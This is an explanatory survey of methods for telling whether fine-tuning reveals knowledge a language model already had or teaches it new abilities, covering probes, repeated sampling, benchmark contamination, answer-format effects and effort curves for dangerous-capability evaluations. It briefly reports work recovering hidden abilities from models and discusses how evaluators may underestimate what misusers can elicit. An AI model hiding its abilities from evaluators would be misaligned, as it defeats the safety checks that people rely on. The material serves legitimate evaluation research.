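One study tested probes on ELMo, an older language model, by having them name each word's part of speech. In a control task, every word got one of 45 labels at random and kept it in all sentences, so a probe could do well only by memorizing each word's label.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
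|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes identified parts of speech equally well, but the largest could also memorize almost any labels. Even the linear probe got 71% of the random labels right. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer.

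Random labels are an imperfect control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in the control task, so pure memorization is the best strategy in that task. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey, notes that it is less clear how to build such controls for properties of whole sentences.

For facts, testing a probe on new questions largely guards against the probe having learned the answers itself, because a probe trained on 500 marriages can't infer from them whom anyone else married. This protection is weaker when a rule connects the training examples to the test questions, because the probe could learn the rule. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) trained linear probes on 1,600 user requests to predict whether a request needs outside information, whether it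 needs any processing, and whether it changes something in the outside world. The probes got all three right for 92.5% to 94.8% of 920 new requests, depending on the model. The same models did much worse when they had to classify the requests themselves after seeing four solved examples.

The hidden states did help on requests with misleading wording, where the probes beat the best classifier trained on the text alone by about 20 to 24 percentage points. But the probes learned from 1,600 labeled requests, while the prompts had four examples. Some labels depend on a convention, such as treating "find a hotel" as changing nothing even if the user means to book one. The gap between the probes and the prompts may therefore be partly due to labeling rules that the probes learned from their training data.

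### Prompts made only of examples

A prompt can also fail to elicit a fact because the model misinterprets the question. *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs* (Wu, Khan and colleagues, 2025) uses prompts that contain no question, only a list of names and numbers such as "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein". A model that continues with 1879 has inferred that the numbers are birth years and supplied Einstein's.

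The researchers compared this method with prompts that people wrote and prompts that a program collected from text. The table gives the average share of facts that four open models got right, first when the models wrote the answer and then when the researchers compared the probabilities of 100 possible answers.

| | Prompts written by people | Prompts collected by a program | Examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
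| Model writes the answer | 45% | 32% | 61% |
| Choice among 100 answers | 71% | 50% | 78% |

None of the examples contained the tested fact, so a birth year that appears only with this method must come from the model's weights or a lucky guess. The lead over human-written prompts shrank from 16 points to 7 when the researchers supplied the possible answers, so more than half of the advantage apparently came from getting the model to answer in the expected form.

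The examples do more here than in ordinary few-shot prompting because they have to convey the question, and wrong pairs make it unclear. When the prompt included the words "was born in", Llama 2 7B still gave the right birth year for the physicist Peter Grünberg, 1939, even though the years in the examples were false. Without those words, it answered 2007. Examples also show which answers are common. On the positions that athletes play, accuracy rose from 17% to 43% when choosing among 100 answers, and a model could get part of that gain by favoring the positions it had just seen.

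Wu and colleagues then tested 49 models on 20,000 facts of 50 kinds. They could extract fewer facts from instruction-tuned models than from the base models. If instruction tuning mainly added facts, we would expect the opposite. But it may still have added some, and a model trained for conversation may simply be worse at continuing a bare list.

### One right answer in many attempts

Repeated sampling needs neither a probe nor a special prompt. Researchers let the model answer the same question $k$ times and count the question as solved if any of the answers is right. The share of questions solved is called pass@k. For a question that the model gets right with probability $p$ in each attempt, the expected value is

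$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

This formula rewards guessing as well as rare knowledge. A model that picks at random among equally likely answers would get these results:

| Possible answers | One attempt | 16 attempts | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 99% | 100% |
| 30 | 3% | 42% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.6% | 12% |

A model guessing at random would therefore "solve" 99% of MMLU within 16 attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) describes a case of this. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved every problem in a set of probability problems within 8,192 attempts, but the answers took only 30 different values.

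They propose counting only problems that a model gets right in at least a given share of attempts. On average over five kinds of mathematics problem, including probability, Qwen reached a 20% success rate on 14.9% of problems and an 80% rate on only 1.1%. After reinforcement learning with a common method, these figures rose to 22.7% and 12.0%. Such a threshold excludes lucky guesses, but it also excludes problems that the model solves properly once in a hundred attempts, and these rare solutions can be a sign of latent ability. It is better to read the solutions, or to use tasks that nobody can guess, such as writing a program that must pass many tests.

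A failure to find the answer is also hard to interpret. In the experiment with Gekhman's probe, the models ranked some answers first even though they never produced them in 1,000 attempts.

### Whether reinforcement learning goes beyond the base model

Repeated sampling is the main evidence in a dispute about reinforcement learning, which makes solutions that pass an automatic check more probable. If the base model already produces a correct solution occasionally, training may only make that solution more frequent.

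*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning currently only makes models more likely to find answers they could already produce. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. To check whether correct answers were lucky guesses, the researchers read a base model's successful solutions to 25 GSM8K problems that it got right less than 5% of the time. For 24 of them, at least one solution had correct reasoning. In programming, where guessing hardly helps, they relied on whether the code passed its tests.

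*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also reports that reinforcement learning can make a model lose solutions that the base model could find. According to Yue and colleagues, training the model on a stronger model's solutions can instead add new ways of reasoning.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked at 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved each of the 29 within 64 attempts. Its attempts succeeded 23.5% of the time on average, far too often to be guesses, since the answer could be any number.

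In a slightly different model, much of the early gain came from formatting. Du and colleagues identified directions in the hidden states that training had strengthened, and added them to the untrained model's hidden states at a late layer. Under a grader that required certain tags around the answer, accuracy rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% after reinforcement learning. Accuracy without the tag requirement changed much less. However, 2,000 further training steps raised accuracy without the requirement from 30.0% to 40.8%, which Du and colleagues regard as a real gain in reasoning.

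*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes a method that draws answers from a sharpened version of the base model's probabilities. For example, if two solutions have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, squaring and rescaling them gives 0.69 and 0.31. With this method and one answer per question, the base model nearly matched its reinforcement-trained version on the kind of task used in that training and sometimes beat it on others. The method uses no information about which answers are right, so it can't have taught the model the tasks.

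The best evidence on the other side comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025). Sun, Cao and colleagues invented a small programming language, which no model could have seen in pretraining, for puzzles about sorting robots. Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 12,800 attempts at 100 test puzzles (128 per puzzle), so its average success rate was probably below 1 in 4,000. Ordinary reinforcement learning also failed, because there were no correct solutions to reward.

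Sun and colleagues then rewarded programs for the share of tests they passed, and later rewarded only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then suddenly climbed to nearly 100%. By Li and Liu's definition, this is teaching at any realistic budget, because training extended what the model could produce.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains the usual failure in the same way. If every attempt at a problem fails, all the attempts get the same reward, and the problem has no effect on the update. Across five models, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 0.5 percentage points. When the team first trained the models on a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems near or beyond their limit, and repeated this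 over three rounds, the share was 9.8 points higher than for the base models. The models could have learned new methods from the teacher's solutions, or learned how to use methods they already had.

Learning to combine familiar steps falls between gaining a new capability and gaining access to old knowledge. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, therefore proposes measuring, before training, how often the base model samples a complete solution and how well it does each step separately. Yuan and colleagues had reported that models that knew two functions could learn through reinforcement learning to apply one to the result of the other, but *Select and Improve* (2026) found no improvement on longer chains of problems unless earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two. Qu's experiments with three small models also found that models that did every step reliably could still fail to improve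 if they never sampled a complete solution. A modest amount of training on combinations was enough to change that.

The evidence suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics improves models' access to abilities they already had, rather than giving them new ones. Most exceptions involve either much longer training or extra information, such as partial credit or a teacher's solutions.

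### Switching off attention heads

If a model improves when researchers remove part of it, the improvement can't come from anything they added. The attention part of each layer consists of several heads, which separately select information from earlier tokens. In *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) searched for heads that a model does better without. They set the output of at most three heads to zero and left all the weights unchanged.

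They first switched off one head at a time and measured accuracy on a set of labeled examples, 2,000 for most tasks. They kept the ten best candidates, tried every pair and triple among them, and tested the winning choice on separate questions. The table gives the gains in percentage points. BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a text.

| Task | SmolLM3 3B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
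| Arithmetic | 13.1 | 1.4 | 6.3 |
| BoolQ | 2.4 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| HellaSwag | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| MBPP (programming) | 1.6 | 1.8 | 5.2 |

SmolLM3's arithmetic score rose from 70.4% to 83.5%, which cut its errors by 44%. With 1,000 test problems, a gain that large is far beyond chance. In programming, it solved eight more problems out of 500, which could easily be luck.

The labeled examples influenced the model only through the choice of heads. SmolLM3 has 576 heads, so naming three of them takes

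$$\log_2 \binom{576}{3} = \log_2 31{,}684{,}800 \approx 24.9 \text{ bits}$$

Twenty-five bits is about an eighth of what the 13 numbers in TinyLoRA can store, and far less than the short prompts that raise scores contain. It can't hold the answers to 1,000 sums or much of a method for adding numbers, so SmolLM3 must already have had what it needed to get the extra answers right. The experiment doesn't show whether the three heads had disturbed the calculation itself or only the way the model wrote the result. All three models had also been through instruction tuning, so the ability may not have come from pretraining.

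Nguyen and colleagues mention earlier work in which some attention heads favored knowledge from the model's weights and others favored the text in the prompt. Switching off heads involved in conflicts between the two improved question answering. To show how ordinary training could produce a harmful head, they analyzed a small attention model with two tasks. One task requires ignoring a feature, and the other requires giving it a weight of, say, 2. The feature doesn't distinguish the tasks, so training gives it a weight of 1, which causes a squared error of 1 on each task.

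They proved that training from small random weights concentrates each feature in one of the model's three heads. With probability 4/9, the head with the disputed feature carries neither of the other two features. Switching that head off then reduces the error on the first task to 0 but raises the error on the second to 4. The overall result is worse, even though a benchmark for the first task would show a large improvement.

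Nobody has shown that this is what happened in SmolLM3. The search could also miss useful combinations, because it tried only heads that ranked in the top ten individually. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden ability. Fine-tuning could similarly raise a score by weakening a head that interferes with the task. Training only the top layers can directly weaken such a head only if the head is in one of those layers.

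## What a gain on a fixed benchmark can consist of

Probes, prompts and repeated sampling can show that a base model already had some of the answers. To explain a particular gain, a researcher also has to estimate how much each possible cause contributed. A fixed benchmark uses the same questions and grading each time, but the score can rise for at least nine reasons. The last two in the table can raise it even if the model hasn't improved.

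| Possible part of the gain | Comparison that tests for it |
|---|---|
| Answer format | The trained model against the base model with a few solved examples in the prompt |
| Less preference for certain letters | Both models with the options in every rotation |
| Familiarity with the kind of question | Both models after the same training on other questions of that kind |
| Leaked or duplicated questions | Questions with and without a close match in the training data |
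| A shared skill | A different benchmark that needs the same skill |
| Old facts made accessible | Questions about facts that the training data neither state nor imply |
| New facts | Questions about facts in the training data against questions about held-out facts |
| Selection on the test set | Fresh questions that played no part in choosing the settings |
| Chance | The standard error and repeated training runs |

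The comparisons overlap. Solved examples in a prompt, for instance, show the answer format but can also weaken a preference for one letter.

### Answer format

If a few solved examples in the prompt raise the base model's score as much as training does, the model didn't need new weights to reach that score. The comparison is fair only if the base model gets a suitable prompt. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that two Qwen2.5 base models did much worse with the official chat template, the markers that separate a user's turn from the assistant's. A researcher who uses that low score as the baseline will credit training with gains that a plain prompt would also have produced.

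Scores also depend on the grading rules. According to *Same Answer, New Box* (2026), if the evaluation code for Qwen2.5-Math can't extract a letter from A to E in the usual way on a multiple-choice question, it looks for one in the text. A stricter grader would mark some of the same responses wrong.

Training can also teach a model which answers are possible. *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (2023) compared models fine-tuned on instructions containing correct examples with models fine-tuned on instructions containing misleading ones. With up to 50 training questions per task, the two did almost equally well, and at 200 the correct examples gave only a slight advantage. Sun and Dredze found that matching the format used in fine-tuning mattered most for copies of the model saved early in pretraining.

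Another check is to ask the same questions in a different format. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) found that fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions mainly raised multiple-choice accuracy and hardly changed how consistently the models answered across four formats. A gain that disappears when the model has to write the answer is probably not a gain in general knowledge of the subject, though it may still reflect knowledge that the model can use in only one format. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026), a model became competent at completing factual sentences after 70,000 pretraining steps, at multiple-choice questions after 99,000, and at negated multiple-choice questions only after 868,000.

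### Preference for certain letters

Researchers can test for letter preferences by asking every question once per rotation of its options. Each right answer then appears once under each letter, so a model can't gain by learning that C is the most common answer. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) applied this test to 41 open models on 12 benchmarks. On benchmarks with at least three options, accuracy varied by an average of 16.7 points depending on which letter held the right answers.

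Correcting for the preference raised accuracy much less. Dividing out each model's letter preference, as Zheng and colleagues had proposed, added 0.5 points on average. Combining the probabilities from each order of the options with those from the reverse order added 2.8 points, but it also added 6.2 points to the share of questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in every rotation. So the letter preference alone could explain only a small gain in most of these models, though it can explain far more in a weak model that chooses A almost every time.

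The rotations also give an upper limit. Suppose that a model's score for an option is the sum of its support for the content, $c_i$, and a fixed preference for the letter. If the model picks option $i$ over option $j$ in all $K$ rotations, adding up the $K$ comparisons gives

$$K c_i + \sum_{\ell} b_\ell \;\ge\; K c_j + \sum_{\ell} b_\ell$$

where $b_\ell$ is the preference for letter $\ell$. The sums cancel, so $c_i \ge c_j$, and the model would still choose option $i$ with no letter preference. Removing a fixed preference can therefore change only the answers that vary between rotations. If 12% of a model's answers vary, this cause can't add more than 12 points to its average accuracy over the rotations.

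A drop after reordering can have causes other than letter preference. *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* (2024) found that every tested model did worse when the options changed places. If letter preferences were the only cause, some models should have improved. Perhaps the models had partly memorized the original questions. The test can also miss a bias on easy questions. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) reports that position bias in four commercial models was detectable only where accuracy was roughly between 60% and 95%.

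### Training on the test task

A model can improve on a benchmark by practicing the kind of question it contains, without seeing any of the test questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. They don't consider it cheating, and they include indirect forms, such as choosing pretraining data by its effect on benchmark scores.

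One study split 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion weights, into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after. Around then, developers began to report including instructions and question-and-answer text in pretraining data. With the same pretraining compute, the newer models scored 7.3 points higher on MMLU and 19.1 points higher on GSM8K.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave every model the same task training before testing it. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. The gap between newer and older models shrank to 0.5 points on both benchmarks. The older models gained far more from the training than the newer ones, and some rose from chance to well above it.

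They also changed the form of the questions. In a cloze test, the prompt contains only the question, and the evaluation program compares the probabilities of the full answer texts. HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, normally use this method. The table gives the gap between newer and older models in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Cloze test | Multiple-choice test | Multiple-choice test after equal training |
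|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The newer models did better only when they had to answer by choosing a letter. If they had memorized test questions or learned more facts, they should also have done better on the cloze version. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that the newer models' lead on MMLU came largely from being better at answering multiple-choice questions.

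Training on practice questions also revealed knowledge in small models that had seemed to have none. Before this training, the older models scored above chance on MMLU only if they were about as large as Pythia 6.9B or larger, but after 64,000 questions, models about the size of Pythia 410M did so too.

The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. Training on six hundred thousand mathematics problems was enough for the older models to match the newer ones, but it could also have taught them a good deal of mathematics, so the equal scores don't show that they already had the newer models' ability.

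### Whether equal training makes comparisons fair

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the remedy to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned every model on each benchmark's own training questions, which took 1,464 fine-tuned models, and compared how the benchmarks ranked them. Before this training, two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better about 76% of the time. Afterwards they agreed about 88% of the time. (These shares follow from rank correlations of 0.52 and 0.76, ignoring ties.)

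Much of what training brought out seems to depend on pretraining. Base models that were better at predicting ordinary text before fine-tuning tended to score higher afterwards, with a rank correlation of 0.78. This fits the view that fine-tuning gives access to old knowledge, but better base models may also learn more from the same examples. Zhang and colleagues say the score after training measures a model's potential, and recommend keeping the direct score to judge whether a model is ready to use.

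The choice of practice questions can undermine the method. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned copies of one model on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. The copies' accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, differed by more than 16 points. They also object that the MMLU practice set consists largely of reading comprehension, while MMLU tests knowledge. This mismatch is a weakness if the aim is to prepare every model fully, but it helps in testing for old knowledge, because reading-comprehension exercises can't have supplied most of the facts needed for MMLU.

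Wang and Heckel's alternative uses reinforcement learning and only one labeled example. The model then trains on the test questions without their answers. It writes 32 responses to each question, and training rewards those that agree with the most common answer. To check for overfitting, the researchers trained models on half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other half, where the models did almost as well.

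Fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B led the base model by an average of 27 points in the papers that introduced them, but the lead almost vanished after Wang and Heckel's procedure. A Llama base model rose from 0.6% to 40.5% on MATH-500, and the gap between it and a fine-tuned version shrank from 49.4 points to 5.75. The earlier scores came from other papers, so differences in prompts and grading may account for some of the change. DeepSeek's distilled models, which were trained on a stronger model's solutions, kept an advantage, so they may have learned something from those solutions that brief practice can't bring out.

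### Training on wrong answers

Interpreting a single model's gain requires a different control from comparing models. One such control is to train a copy of the model on the same questions with the answers shuffled. For four-option questions, a quarter of the shuffled answers will be right by chance, but each wrong option will appear just as often. The copy can learn to answer with a letter and lose any preference for option A, but it can't learn which answers are right.

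*OraclePhys* (2026) used this control when fine-tuning a model on structural mechanics. The copy trained on shuffled rankings stayed close to the base model, so learning the format didn't explain the gain from correct rankings. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) describes a stricter version that changes half of the answers but keeps the frequency of each answer the same, so a difference in answer frequencies can't produce the gain.

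*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) showed that base models can also learn to follow instructions from training on responses alone. The training data never showed which response belonged to which instruction, so the models must already have learned much of that connection.

Reinforcement learning has a similar control, in which rewards are unrelated to correctness. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The random rewards contained no information about mathematics, so nearly three quarters of the gain from correct rewards didn't depend on such information. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes using such training to test what a model can already reach.

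Researchers disagree about what the random rewards brought out. One explanation is that the training method happened to strengthen a habit of reasoning in code. Another is that training helped the model recall memorized test questions. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

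Training a model on shuffled answers for long enough teaches it to give every letter the same probability, whatever the question, and its score falls towards 25%. A poor score after this kind of training is therefore weak evidence that format played no part. The training should be short, and the best score it reaches is only a lower limit on what format can add.

### Duplicated questions and shared skills

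If a test question appears in the training data, the model may have memorized the answer. Searching for identical passages finds only the most obvious cases. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) also looked for semantic duplicates, which are training examples that are worded differently but teach a model to solve the same problem. They searched 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining text and all its later training data, and found semantic duplicates for every problem in MBPP and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition programming tasks. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

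Training on duplicates of some benchmark questions can also raise scores on questions with no duplicates in the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies or rewritten versions of half a benchmark's questions, then tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark.

| Training | Duplicated half | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR: none | | 66.0% | 28.3% |
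| MuSR: exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR: rewritten versions | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |
| MBPP: none | | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP: exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP: rewritten versions | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

Training on exact copies of MBPP problems mostly helped with those same problems, as expected from memorization. Training on MuSR helped equally with both halves of MuSR but not with the related benchmark. The model had probably learned a method for this kind of puzzle from Claude Opus 4.5's worked solutions, which were used as the training answers. Training on rewritten MBPP problems also helped with the related benchmark, which suggests a more general improvement in programming, although the gain on the other half of MBPP was only about twice its standard error.

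Holding out half of a benchmark is therefore a weak test of general ability. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also reporting a related benchmark on which the model scores well above chance. The related benchmark they chose for MuSR didn't meet this condition. Olmo 3 scored 28%, close to the 24% expected from guessing, so the benchmark may have been too hard to show any improvement.

In their experiment with a more realistic amount of duplication, the effect was still large. When rewritten MuSR problems made up 500 of 10,000 training examples, three models scored about 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of MuSR than copies trained without them. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the copy trained without duplicates got worse during training.

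Better searches for overlap between training and test data combine several methods. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test problems by looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Researchers can then report accuracy separately for questions with and without a match. If accuracy improves only on questions with a match, memorization is the likely cause.

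### A worked example

Suppose researchers train the top layers of a model and test it on 1,000 four-option questions. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Model and test | Score |
|---|---|
| Base model | 52% |
| Base model with a few solved examples | 60% |
| Top layers trained on shuffled answers | 61% |
| Top layers trained on true answers | 66% |
| The same trained model on 1,000 questions about held-out facts | 65% |
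| The same trained model on 1,000 questions about invented facts absent from training | 25% |

Training raised the score by 14 points. Solved examples in the prompt produced 8 of those points without changing any weights. The examples may have helped with the format, the letter preference or both. Testing the base model with rotated answer options would help to separate the two.

Training on shuffled answers raised the score by 9 points, one more than the prompt did, which is too small a difference to tell from chance. Training on the true answers added another 5 points, so that part of the gain depended on information about which options were right. Those 5 points could come from easier access to old facts, a better way of answering such questions, new facts or leaked questions.

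The held-out facts help test the last two possibilities. If the base model also scores 52% on questions about those facts, training raised its score there by 13 points, to 65%, and facts in the training data can't explain that gain. New facts and leaked questions would then account for about one of the original 14 points. Without the base model's score there, the 65% would show very little, because the held-out questions might be easier.

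The model scores 25% on invented facts, which is what guessing would give, so it probably hasn't learned a trick such as choosing the longest option, provided the researchers wrote the invented options in the same way as the real ones. It may still have learned a skill that needs some knowledge, such as eliminating options it knows to be wrong, which it could use on held-out facts but not on invented ones. The 4-point advantage of the true-answer model on held-out facts (65% against 61%, if the shuffled-answer model does equally well there) may therefore come from old facts, this skill or both.

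The prompt and the training may have corrected different questions, so the subtraction doesn't show how many both corrected. The 140 extra right answers after training may also be a net figure, such as 200 new right answers minus 60 new errors. Researchers should compare the runs question by question, and also test the trained model with the solved examples in its prompt. If it then scores much higher than 66%, the prompt is supplying something that training didn't.

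### Sampling error and the best of eight

A benchmark is a sample of the questions someone could have asked. For a model that would get a share $p$ of all such questions right, the standard error of its score on $n$ questions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{1000}} \approx 1.5 \text{ percentage points}$$

A score of 60% on 1,000 questions is compatible with a true accuracy between about 57% and 63%. When two models are tested on separate sets of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 2.1 points.

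In the worked example, this matters most for the effect of new facts. The trained model's one-point advantage on the original questions has a 95% range of about −3 to +5 points, so new facts could explain none of what the true answers added, or all of it. Narrowing the range to plus or minus one point would take about 17,000 questions in each set, more than MMLU contains.

Comparing two models on the same questions is more precise because the questions are equally hard for both comparisons. Suppose that, of the 1,000 questions, the true-answer model alone gets 80 right and the shuffled-answer model alone gets 30 right. On the other 890, the models are both right or both wrong, so those questions don't affect the difference. The difference is 5 points, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{110}/1000$, or 1.05 points, instead of 2.1. McNemar's test uses this idea, and *AI Achieves a Perfect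 LSAT Score* (2026) applies it to compare a model's accuracy before and after reordering the options.

Choosing the best result inflates the score. Suppose that researchers train the top 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 8 layers, and each version has a true accuracy of 60%. If the eight test results are independent, the highest will be about 1.42 standard errors above the average:

$$1.42 \times 1.55 \approx 2.2 \text{ points}$$

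The researchers would report about 62% for a model that is no better than the others. If they also try three learning rates for each number of layers, they have 24 results to choose from, and the expected inflation rises to about 3 points. In practice, versions of the same model tested on the same questions tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors in their scores have a correlation of 0.75, the inflation from choosing among eight results falls to about 1.1 points.

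Selection could also produce the drop from 66% to 65% in the worked example. If 66% was the best of eight results, we would expect a slightly lower score on fresh questions even if the model had learned no new facts.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) lists three ways test information reaches a model: related examples on both sides of the split, near-duplicates, and repeated use of the same test set. The usual way to avoid repeated use is to choose the settings with a separate validation set and use the test set once. Zhang and colleagues did this when they chose among three learning rates for each of their 1,464 models.

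The base model or a competing method also needs comparable tuning. A recent part of *Physics of Language Models* compares model designs after training each at its two or three best learning rates. Its summary reports each design's highest score on each task. This inflates the scores somewhat, but every design gets the same treatment, and an appendix lists each run separately. Comparing the best of eight top-layer runs with a single prompt favors training. Training results also vary with the order of the examples and other random choices. The standard error of one score doesn't include this variation, but repeating each run with several random seeds measures it.

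### Testing whether depth matters

None of these controls shows that the top layers were the right ones to train. For that, researchers have to train the same number of parameters elsewhere. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers of equal size, the comparison could include three runs:

1. Train layers 29 to 32, the four nearest the output.
2. Train layers 15 to 18, in the middle.
3. Train a random eighth of the weights in every layer.

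Each run trains about 872 million weights. All runs should use the same examples, and either all or none should train the output projection. The best learning rate may differ between runs, so the researchers should try the same number of rates for each and choose the best one using the validation set. With LoRA, they can compare rank-16 matrices in four layers with rank-2 matrices in all 32, which have the same total number of parameters.

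If all three runs reach 66%, the gain doesn't depend on which layers are trained. If the top-layer run reaches 66% and the other two runs reach 61%, the gain depends partly on the position of the trained layers. If the middle layers do best, as they did in some of the earlier comparisons, the top layers were a poor choice even though training them raised the score.

Running the shuffled-answer control at each depth would show how much of the gain depends on which layers are tuned. For example, tuning the top layers might give 61% with shuffled answers and tuning the middle layers only 55%, while both give 66% with true answers. The top layers would then be better at learning the format but have no advantage in the final score. Differences of one or two points are hard to establish with 1,000 questions, so each run needs to be repeated with several seeds.

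### What to report

A report of a gain from training the top layers should state:

- the base model's score with the best prompt found, the number of solved examples in it, and the grading rules
- which layers the researchers trained, how they numbered them, how many parameters this involved, and whether it included the output projection
- where the training examples came from, and how the researchers searched for exact and reworded copies of test questions
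- scores for the base and trained models with the options in every rotation
- the score after training on shuffled answers
- both models' scores on held-out facts and on a related benchmark
- scores from training equally many parameters in the middle layers and at random positions
- every setting tried, with its result, and how the researchers chose the final one
- the number of questions that changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong, the standard error, and the variation between seeds

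## What the gain says about the model's abilities

Suppose an evaluator has worked out how much of a gain comes from each cause, as in the example where training the top layers raised a score from 52% to 66%. The trained copy can score 66% whatever the cause. The cause affects what the evaluator can conclude about the base model and about what other people who obtain it could do with it.

If training gave the model access to knowledge it already had, the base score understated what the model could do. Other people can probably reach a similar score with little effort, perhaps with different examples or no training. In the example, adding a few solved questions to the prompt produced 8 of the 14 points. If training taught the model something new, 66% overstates what the original model could do, but it still shows what anyone with similar examples and the means to train the model can achieve.

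When the ability is dangerous, the content of the training examples also matters. Teaching a model a dangerous method requires data that describe it, so whoever wrote the data already had much of the knowledge. Elicitation can work without such data. Greenblatt and colleagues recovered hidden abilities in some subjects by training on others, so a person who knows little about a subject might get expert answers from a model after training it on something harmless. A small gain from unrelated examples can therefore be more worrying than a large gain from examples that cover the whole subject.

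### A curve instead of a single score

A single score doesn't show how much work it took to get. An evaluator could instead report the best score reached at each level of effort:

$$S(e) = \text{best score from any method tried that costs at most } e$$

In this invented comparison, effort is the number of training examples. The curve starts with the best prompt's result and can't fall as effort grows, because if a training run makes the model worse, a better result from fewer examples still counts.

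| Training examples | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 50% |
| 10 | 58% | 52% |
| 100 | 62% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 66% |
| 10,000 | 64% | 78% |

Model B is ahead of Model A by 10 points without training, behind by 6 after 100 examples, and ahead by 14 after 10,000. Most of Model A's gain comes from the first ten examples, which looks like elicitation of knowledge it already had. Most of Model B's gain comes after the first hundred, which suggests that training taught it something new, though a poor training method could produce the same curve.

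Suppose a score of 60% would be dangerous. If we interpolate on a logarithmic scale, Model A reaches that score with about 32 examples and Model B with about 250. An evaluator who tested the models only before fine-tuning would consider B the greater risk, but someone with 50 examples could make only A dangerous, although someone with 10,000 could do more with B.

The best measure of effort depends on what is scarce. If an expert has to write each example, the number of examples is a good measure. The number of trained parameters is a less useful measure, since training a few more layers often takes little extra effort. Vergara-Browne and colleagues already plot score against one such measure, program length, for both prompts and training.

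In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, distinguishes people who might misuse a model by their technical skill, knowledge of the subject and computing power. An evaluator could estimate how much effort each group is able to put in and read the score off the curve at that point. The effort should include failed attempts, because someone who needs 24 training runs to find good settings has put in more effort than the best run alone required.

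### Whether fine-tuning sets an upper limit

For safety decisions, evaluators often want to claim that nobody will get a model to perform above a certain level. They usually can't test the harm itself, so they build a substitute task, get the highest score they can, and use it to estimate what the model could do in practice. If other people can get better performance from the model than the evaluators did, the estimate will be too low.

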